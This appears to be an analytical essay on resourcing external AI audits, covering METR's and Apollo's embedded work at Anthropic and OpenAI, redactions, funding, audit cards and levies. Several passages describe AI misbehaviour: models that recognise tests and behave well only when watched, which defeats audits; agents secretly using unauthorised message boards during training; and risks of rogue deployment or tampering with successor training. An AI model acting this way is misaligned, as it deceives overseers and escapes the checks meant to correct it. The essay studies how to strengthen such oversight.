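Findings can also lose their qualifications when they are reported to the public. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. The one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the doubling but left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. The example proves little about clean audits, because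 one sentence has limited room for detail and this finding was alarming rather than reassuring. But a reassuring finding would be summarized in the same way.

Financial auditing offers better data on the link between effort and results. *Audit effort and earnings management* (2008), by Constantinos Caramanis and Clive Lennox, covers 9,738 audits in Greece. When auditors worked fewer hours, companies were more likely to have adjusted their reported profits upward, for example to turn a small loss into a small profit. This is a correlation, but auditors usually spend more time on clients that look suspicious, which would tend to hide the pattern. Investors normally see a standard audit opinion but not how many hours the audit took.

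New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They could not conclude that the others had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it. If employers with poor results are less likely to publish, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are. The required audit also covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so a job applicant who reads only that a tool has passed an "independent bias audit" could easily assume it was tested for all of these.

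AI companies have cited outside tests at launches since at least March 2023, when OpenAI published a system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) for GPT-4. The card reported that the Alignment Research Center, the organisation from which METR later split off, had found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself and gathering resources without human help. It also disclosed that the testers could not train the model further and did not have the final version, which was better in ways relevant to the test. The clean result therefore concerned a weaker model than the one customers received, but readers had to go through the details to learn that.

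Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is a more recent example. It mentions "several reviews" of the company's risk reports by METR and links to them, but does not give their findings, one of which was that a report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. The omission is understandable because the announcement was about access, not the safety of any model. Still, it shows that the existence of an audit can become a selling point whatever its result.

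None of this measures how much readers overrate small AI audits. The third step of the argument is plausible but remains the least tested.

### The case against METR as a check on Anthropic

Several companies promised outside evaluators more access in the autumn of 2026, and critics asked how useful it would be. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes one objection in its title. In terms of the calculation above, access raises an audit's detection power only if the auditor has the time, skill and compute to use it. A reader who learns that evaluators had company laptops and desks knows where they could have looked, but not how likely they were to find a flaw. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, made a similar point about METR's staff at Anthropic, saying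 that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Gyges (2026) made a much harsher attack in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, subtitled "No." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges considers the comparison indefensible and criticizes METR's size, independence and lack of authority.

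#### Size

METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges believes that only a small fraction of METR's employees evaluate models, and that METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

Small teams have found real problems despite their limited coverage. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, long before automating it fully. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's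 evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

A few careful readers could find these faults with very few tokens. Low detection power weakens only clean results. If a small team finds a miscounted answer or a working jailbreak, the finding is as solid as it would be from a team of a thousand. So the small size of METR's audit is a reason to be less reassured about the topics on which it had no criticism, but not a reason to doubt its criticisms of Anthropic.

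#### Independence

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that the free tokens METR accepts are worth cash, and traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, whose primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND tacitly expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others have attacked evaluators for their closeness to the effective altruism movement.

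The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that the AI safety community's work on evaluations has ended up helping the companies. A commenter replied that people also move between Wall Street and its regulators, because expertise is rare, and that critics should point to specific bad decisions instead of associations. The commenter thought a better argument in the essay was that evaluators may fear losing API access if they speak out.

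An auditor's need for compute can affect its independence. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators not to hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Donated tokens don't enrich METR's staff, but they arguably make METR operationally dependent on the companies it examines.

METR's decisions are mixed evidence of its independence. It called Anthropic's February argument inadequate, which a captured evaluator would have avoided. But after its study of four companies, it admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims it could not solidly defend. Neither fact shows what METR would do if a damaging finding put its access at risk.

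#### Authority

Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, who work for the state. Gyges complains that Anthropic could have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers.

The prospect of outside review may improve a developer's behaviour even if the reviewer has no power. A developer that expects an outsider to check its survey data has a reason to count the answers properly, and even a 30% chance of exposure may deter carelessness if the embarrassment would be large. There are signs that review has this effect on documents. Anthropic sent METR a revised version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 three weeks after the original, before METR published its review in March 2026 (METR, 2026). Evidence that outside review changes how companies train or release models would be more important, but is much harder to find.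 Deterrence also depends on the developer expecting the auditor to notice problems, which is less likely when the audit is small.

#### What METR claims for its work

METR says the assessments it proposes would not provide assurance of safety, which is what its critics accuse it of failing to deliver. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, goes further. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to verify. Cotra argues that outsiders should produce evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible so that others can judge the evaluators too.

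This modesty limits the damage only if readers see it. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues of Anthropic's August risk report is a good example. It opens by stating how little the reviewers had to work with and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, so anyone who reads those lines should not mistake it for a thorough audit. But the White House pledge refers to auditors and Amodei to bank supervisors, and both comparisons imply more scrutiny than METR claims to provide.

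### Models that recognise tests

More money would make most audits better at detecting problems, but it does little when a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently once in use.

Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 ordinary tasks, but recognises 99 out of 100 tests and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor will then see a failure only once in 100,000 tests on average, and needs 300,000 tests instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that recognition varies randomly from test to test. If all the auditor's tests share a feature that lets the model recognise them, the auditor will see no failures, however many tests it runs. The concern is realistic, because the detector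 that OpenAI's researchers built recognised nearly all traditional tests, although a model that can recognise a test will not necessarily change its behaviour.

If an audit has no power to detect a flaw, a clean result should leave a 20% chance of a flaw unchanged. A clean result can even raise that chance, to about 22% if auditors wrongly flag one sound model in ten while a deceptive model passes every time.

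Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. The results in the previous section suggest that such access will help less reliably than hoped, since probes for lying performed much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on.

### Versions that nobody outside tested

An audit of the model that customers will receive does not cover earlier versions. Staff may have used a model for months before its release, or may use one that the company never releases, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Earlier checkpoints can also show how a model came to behave well. If a model schemed openly halfway through training and stopped as soon as the developer began to penalise scheming, an auditor would want to know whether it had lost the tendency or learned to hide it, but the final checkpoint looks the same in both cases.

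Amodei's September proposal recognised this, and asked embedded evaluators to help assess training pipelines and processes as well as completed models.

Developers with full access to every version can miss things too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, reports that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of one of its safety classifiers, which it had not noticed at the time. Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse. It had the compute, logs and source code throughout, but apparently nobody was checking whether the classifier was running where everybody assumed it was.

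### What readers can't see

METR had far more resources for its work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 than for its earlier visits. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. That is close to 140 days of staff time, compared with thirty for the test of OpenAI's monitoring. The staff held about fifteen interviews and used free tokens mostly to analyse data.

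Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal figures on training, and time with researchers who could explain the numbers. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

The audit behind METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, did not produce a clean result. The evaluators compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. They agreed that the models that existed on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research,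 "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, the company considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, and METR calculated from one of its leading indicators that the acceleration was 1.97. An outsider with access to the private version could see that the public statement was only narrowly defensible.

The main assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), has a different weakness. The evaluators write that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

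The evidence that remains public supports only a loose conclusion. The published analysis relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR considered most of them about equally consistent with the data. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. A reader with only these figures could believe that progress had barely accelerated or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR's view that the true figure is probably close to two also depends on evidence that readers can't examine.

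Under Bayes' rule, a reader who wants to use an auditor's conclusion needs some idea of how likely the auditor was to reach it if it were false. Readers normally get that from the evidence and the method. When most of the evidence is missing, they have to estimate how reliable the auditor's judgment is instead. METR, quoted by Brinsa, acknowledges that readers must rely on that judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

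Readers also guess at what the missing evidence contains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, and says both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. Redaction can therefore leave readers too alarmed or too reassured, depending on what they already believe.

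More API credits would not have changed any of this, but better publication terms might have. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where they are relying on trust. Heavy redaction is also avoidable. In the February and March study of four companies, METR could state that no company had withheld anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

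### Audit cards

Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation report include a structured "audit card" covering six subjects: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each subject, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 to see how much of this auditors and developers already disclosed. A report got two points for comprehensive information on a subject, one for minimal information and zero if it didn't cover the subject. They scored only the reporting, not the quality of the evaluations.

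| Subject | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information on access and resources, and each of those scored one point, so none described its budget comprehensively. No report specified what would make its findings obsolete. Of 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, only two called for disclosure of auditors' access and resources. METR's reports from 2026 disclose considerably more about time, payment and redactions, so current practice is probably better than these scores indicate, at least at METR.

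The checklist that accompanies the card asks how much compute and time the auditors had, how many people took part, whether they could carry out everything they had planned, and which constraints narrowed the work. These are the right questions, but the answers leave readers to work out for themselves what the audit could have missed. Few readers will do that, so the auditor should. A useful statement of an audit's budget would contain the following:

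| What to disclose | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Queries and tokens used on each version of the model, and their value at list price | How the audit compares with the developer's own tests |
| Number of different tasks, attempts at each, and the token limit per attempt | Whether repetition or low limits reduced the chance of finding a flaw |
| Staff days, and days spent on site | How much of the material people could have read |
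| Who supplied the tokens, and who could cut them off | How far the auditor depended on the developer |
| Requests the developer refused, and planned tests the auditor did not run | Where a clean result means only that nobody looked |
| The rarest failure that the audit had a 95% chance of finding | How much weight to give a clean result |
| Changes that would make the findings out of date | When to stop relying on them |

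The most important entry in the report of a clean result is the rarest failure the audit could have detected. For simple tests, an auditor can calculate this in one line. An auditor who ran 3,600 different agent tasks without a failure could report a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in one task in 1,200, but only a 30% chance for one in 10,000. The auditor should add that both figures assume the tasks resemble real use and the model did not recognise the tests. Auditors can't calculate such a number for an investigation based on interviews and documents, so they have to list what they did not examine instead.

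METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Stating the scope lets readers check whether a newer model still falls within it.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time, which auditors are already short of, and one of their interviewees said that resources are often hard to measure in a chaotic evaluation. Outsiders also can't easily verify what an auditor discloses. Compute should be the easiest item to report accurately, because a developer that donates tokens has its own record of how many the auditor used and could publish that figure too.

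## Proposals for supplying auditors with compute, access and money

Auditors who disclose what they lacked still need a way to get it. Most proposals from the autumn of 2026 would have the developer supply tokens, data, desk space and conversations with staff. The proposals differ mainly in how much the developer gets to decide, and few specify who should pay.

METR reportedly made the most specific request for compute, in October 2026. It wanted transcripts of a company's internal agents, permission to sample from checkpoints, and capacity for about 400 million input tokens a minute, though a lower rate would probably be enough. OpenAI had given the Hugging Face investigators the same 400 million limit for their last visit.

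### What 400 million tokens a minute would cost

At that speed an auditor would use 24 billion tokens an hour. The price depends on the model and on whether the text is already in the cache:

| Model and type of input | Price per million tokens | One hour | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, new text | $8 | $192,000 | $4.6 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, cached text | $0.20 | $4,800 | $115,000 |
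| GPT-6 Astra, new text | $10 | $240,000 | $5.8 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, cached text | $1 | $24,000 | $576,000 |

Output would cost extra, but no auditor would run at full speed all day. At that speed, the $400,000 of credits that supported the whole Hugging Face investigation would buy about two hours of new text on Fable 5.2.

Auditors need the speed for short bursts of work, when they search a whole archive, read the results, refine the question and search again. One search of the Hugging Face transcripts, assuming they total 6.5 billion tokens, takes 16 minutes at the full rate and would take 65 minutes at 100 million tokens a minute. People who already had more output than they could read could probably have waited 65 minutes, so METR seems right that a lower rate would be enough.

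A faster search costs no more than a slow one because it uses the same number of tokens. But it needs more of the developer's capacity at once, which may slow service to customers or the developer's own experiments. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, a full day at top speed would equal about 2.5% of OpenAI's total daily costs in the third quarter of 2026, and one hour a day about 0.1%. A developer could reasonably refuse to reserve the full rate around the clock, but refusing an hour at night would be harder to justify.

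Auditors could also reduce the funding they need by combining searches. Twelve separate searches of the same 6.5 billion tokens would cost $624,000 on Fable 5.2. If the auditor instead asked all twelve questions about each piece of text while it was in the cache, storing the text would cost $65,000 and rereading it eleven times would cost $14,300, about an eighth as much in total. This only works for questions the auditor knows in advance. The Hugging Face investigators got some of their best questions from earlier answers, so they would have had to pay for at least some new searches.

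Sampling from checkpoints needs much less throughput. Rerunning one suspicious situation 1,000 times at $10 a run would cost an auditor $10,000, less than a fifth of the price of one search through the archive. The developer also has to load an old version of the model onto chips that it could use for something else. If that took 64 chips at $3 an hour each, it would cost about $4,600 a day. Checkpoint sampling is the part of METR's request that would have helped most in the Hugging Face case, where the investigators couldn't run the research model.

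### Apollo's case for working inside the company

An auditor can sample from a checkpoint only if the company has kept it and lets outsiders near it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues from this that outsiders should work inside companies with the same access as employees. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo gives several reasons why that isn't enough:

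- Some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every agent and what staff do after an alarm.
- Models may recognise a test, a problem that outsiders can do little about with outputs alone.

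Apollo also points out that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right, since OpenAI never meant to release the model most involved.

It is less clear that embedded evaluators would have caught it. OpenAI's own staff had full access, and its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Outsiders with the same access would have had to look for this behaviour. Suppose a training run produces 10,000 transcripts a day of a million tokens each. Having a model read them all would cost $80,000 a day in input tokens at Fable 5.2's price. Reading a random tenth would cost $8,000, and any behaviour present in at least 29 of that day's transcripts would have at least a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, though the model would still have to recognise it. Embedded evaluators could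 therefore have noticed the message boards affordably, but only with a steady supply of tokens and a reason to spend them on routine reading. Working inside a company increases auditors' need for compute because it gives them much more to read.

### What Anthropic agreed to

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted by Gyges. The evaluators would help assess models and training, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this, without waiting for the other companies.

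Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

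Six people are about a sixth of METR's staff of roughly 35. Placing six at each of the four companies in its spring study would take 24 employees.

The terms of publication have changed quickly:

| Work | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of its risk report, published 20 October | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
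| Assessment of research acceleration, published 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Embedded work, as announced 15 October | Require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, with no veto | Too early to judge |

The categories in the October announcement include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. But Anthropic decides what falls within each category. METR describes a much broader right in its November assessment, perhaps because that work had begun in August.

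Anthropic removed nothing from the review in which it had the most power, probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from the company's report. Auditors who get more access also need more freedom to publish, or most of what they learn from that access will stay inside the company.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also withdrew one of METR's planned checks midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was going to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. The result would have been the first outside figure for a company's safety compute, which is needed to compare what auditors get with what developers spend on the same job.

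The same account describes two pressures on independence. During the project, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Neither pressure has much to do with the supply of tokens. Evaluators who share an office with a company that pays far more than a nonprofit will get job offers, and an auditor with only a few dozen employees can't easily spare the ones who should step aside.

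### What OpenAI agreed to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a pledge like Amodei's on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of the pledge.

The agreements give each group what OpenAI considers necessary for its particular assessment. That can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the responsible staff. All four deal with models during training and internal use. Three of the agreements look like this:

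| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, staff, tools and compute | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training, using the model's internal values | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |
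| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, records from monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits |

METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on another test of the company's monitoring.

METR's part of the deal comes close to what it reportedly asked for in October. METR can sample from checkpoints, read the transcripts and run its own experiments to elicit bad behaviour. But the agreement covers only the largest training run. If a smaller run produced a troublesome research model, METR would have no right to examine it.

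Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work there full time, they will spend about 520 working days in total, compared with about 140 for METR's assessment at Anthropic. They will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

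Each claim needs different resources. To check what training rewarded, Apollo needs the training data and people who remember why they made certain choices. Testing for subversion takes repeated agent runs, and searching the records of internal use takes a great many input tokens. The last claim requires examples of subversive reasoning that the monitors should catch, and Apollo may have to produce those itself. Three of the claims are negative, so even after 520 days of work, a report supporting them will be only as convincing as Apollo's account of what it could have missed.

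OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect what readers can judge. Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish anything it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

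This rule gives the company a say over the kind of evidence Maurice Chiodo thinks auditors need most. An employee who tells an evaluator that staff ignored a warning may have no document to prove it. There is a case for the rule, though, because a junior engineer may be wrong about how a system works.

These terms differ most clearly from the original pledge when an evaluator finds something unexpected. An employee who notices an odd message in a log can usually investigate by asking a colleague or opening a related dataset, but an evaluator with access for a specified purpose has to ask OpenAI to widen the agreement first. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise, which looks like a retreat to a weaker standard. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions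 unacceptable.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its main readers are the researchers whose work it examines, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but customers and governments shouldn't count it as outside scrutiny.

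Anthropic's arrangement is broader on paper, with tools on a par with those of internal teams. OpenAI's lets outsiders run unreleased models, which METR could not do in its first large assessment at Anthropic. Neither company has published a token allowance. Apollo is to receive the compute "needed to conduct independent testing", but outsiders cannot yet tell how much that will be.

### Verifying claims or producing evidence

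How much compute embedded evaluators need also depends on their task. Producing new evidence, as Cotra recommends, takes more tokens and time than checking a claim, which can start from the company's own tests. Evaluators producing new evidence have to form hypotheses and find several ways to test each one, and some of that work will produce nothing useful.

Cotra thinks publishing the evidence would let readers judge the evaluators and have two other benefits. Companies would learn how their competitors handle practical problems such as monitoring, which they find legally and socially difficult to discuss with one another in private. Scientists outside AI companies could help set standards. The Hugging Face report came fairly close to this ideal, although the investigators didn't publish their prompts or code. Redaction removed most of these benefits from the November assessment of Anthropic.

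Irene Solaiman notes that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. Solaiman adds that testing only a model can miss the effect of the software around it, and that assessing a complete agent remains expensive. An outside scientist with the published evidence but no budget could criticise such an assessment without being able to repeat it.

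### What the assurance levels would take

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 offer a way to decide how much auditing to pay for. A company could aim for a certain level, and a government or an insurer could demand one. The levels come without prices, but a rough estimate of the staff costs is possible. Suppose an evaluator costs $250,000 a year including overheads, which is close to METR's reported 2025 budget divided by its present staff:

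| Level | Assumed team | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 3 people for 2 months | $125,000 |
| Moderate | 6 people for 6 months | $750,000 |
| High | 12 people for 3 years | $9 million |
| Very high | 30 people permanently | $7.5 million a year |

Tokens could cost much more than staff. The Hugging Face investigators used about $22,000 in credits per person per day on site, roughly twenty times the cost of a day of an evaluator's time under this assumption. An audit based on interviews and internal figures would need far fewer credits, so two audits at the same level could differ greatly in price. The levels would be more useful to whoever pays if each included a minimum token budget for each kind of test.

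The arrangements of autumn 2026 don't match any level exactly. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were long enough for a limited audit, and its interviews and internal figures went beyond what that level requires. But METR couldn't query the unreleased models, and even a limited audit should include black-box access to several versions. Apollo's four months at OpenAI come closer to a moderate audit, at least for the four claims it will examine. Besides money, the higher levels need methods that don't exist yet for verifying how a company uses its hardware, and a company that accepts outsiders with authority to examine anything.

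### What laws and pledges say about resources

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific of the official texts. Its safety and security chapter, from July 2025, calls for evaluation teams to have compute budgets large enough for long runs, parallel runs and reruns. It also suggests that 20 working days may be an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. It gives no number of tokens, and what counts as an adequate budget will depend on the European Commission's interpretation. Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

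The code lets a signatory go without outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early enough and found none. METR can't serve every company that asks, and the same is probably true of the other specialists. If a lack of funding keeps auditors scarce, signatories could therefore lawfully go without an outside audit.

As Anthropic describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". The six companies that set themselves a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor could meet it with a contract for as little as one afternoon's work. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Companies will therefore have to agree on the scope of their first audits before they know the standards. Auditors should probably insist on a clause that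 lets them revise the scope.

Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. As a company that expects to be audited, it has an interest in how these are arranged. It also knows better than most legislators what an evaluator would need to start work.

### Donated credits and donated money

METR relies on free tokens from companies and on donated money. METR says its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

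In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly nine times its reported 2025 budget. METR could now buy much of what companies give it. A tenth of that sum, $7.1 million, would pay for the credits for about 17 investigations the size of the Hugging Face one, or for 37 hours of new text on Fable 5.2 at 400 million tokens a minute.

Paying the list price for released models would remove one source of METR's dependence on developers at a bearable cost. But unreleased models have no list price and only their developers can supply them, so METR would still rely on goodwill for the most important audits.

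Free credits also create a security problem that paid ones don't, because there is no bill that might reveal a stolen key. Attackers used a key stolen from METR for three weeks. METR explains that the key had no spending limit and that there was no way to set one. Its staff were also used to running very large evaluations and seeing odd rate-limit errors, many of which didn't indicate a problem. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

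Developers worry more about the theft of models and secrets than about the loss of tokens, and they have some reason to. In May 2026 other attackers spent weeks probing METR's systems, apparently for money and possibly in search of access to frontier models. They used agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and attempted to phish staff. METR found no sign that they obtained private data, but it had to turn off nearly all its public services, and its own staff's access to sensitive data, while it investigated. It then hired a head of security and planned to add a full-time security engineer. Security work on this scale is a considerable burden for an organisation of 35 people, and API credits don't pay for it.

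Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, warned in 2025 that rising security requirements would make it harder for outsiders to get access. One answer is to embed evaluators in the company, where they can work on a company laptop and don't need to keep its secrets on a nonprofit's servers. But the company can then see everything they do, including the private test questions that Bucknall and colleagues want to protect. An auditor may therefore want to read sensitive material inside the company and keep its best tests outside until the day it runs them.

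### Fees, and who chooses the auditor

Financial auditors charge the companies they audit, and commercial AI evaluators can do the same. Fees have an advantage over gifts, because an auditor can charge more for a bigger job and hire people on the basis of a contract. METR's refusal to accept fees protects its independence but leaves the size of the field dependent on philanthropists. Fees can also conflict with Anthropic's criteria, which exclude evaluators who depend on the company financially, because a fee that is small for Anthropic could be half the income of a small nonprofit.

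The best evidence on the danger of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

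The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money. A smokestack reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgment about a model's intentions. And random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, whereas only a handful of groups can audit AI models. But the central lesson, that companies can pay for audits without choosing the auditor or setting the fee, probably applies to AI developers too.

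### A levy

Bank supervision has long worked that way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States and keeps examiners inside the largest, funds itself through fees that the banks must pay. Similarly, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to inspect the auditors of public companies and funded it through a fee on those companies, based on their market value. In both cases, a company that dislikes a finding can't reduce its payment in response.

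An AI levy would need a law and a body to collect and distribute the money. That body would have to be competent and hard to capture. It would also need the power to make companies give auditors access, because funding alone would not stop a company from refusing it.

Money, access and legal authority together don't guarantee a good result. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Comparisons of embedded evaluators to bank examiners usually focus on the examiners' access, but this case suggests that following up on findings matters at least as much.

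### Public compute

Governments could also provide computing power for simulated networks, graders and research on open-weight models, which API credits don't cover. Auditors could then use a grader that the audited company didn't build.

Public machines can't run a closed model unless its developer hands over the weights. Developers would be reluctant to do that, although a secure government facility might reassure them more than a nonprofit's office. An auditor who relies on public machines also depends on a government, and governments want things from AI companies, such as military contracts and investment. Public compute is probably best as a supplement for work that doesn't need the newest model.

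### Does a fixed share make sense?

A rule that each developer must devote a fixed share of its spending to outside audits has an obvious appeal. It is simple, and auditors' resources would grow with the industry without a new negotiation each year. If OpenAI's costs stayed at the level of the third quarter of 2026, they would come to about $84 billion a year. The table compares this with an invented developer that spends $100 million:

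| Share of spending | OpenAI | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $8.4 million | $10,000 |
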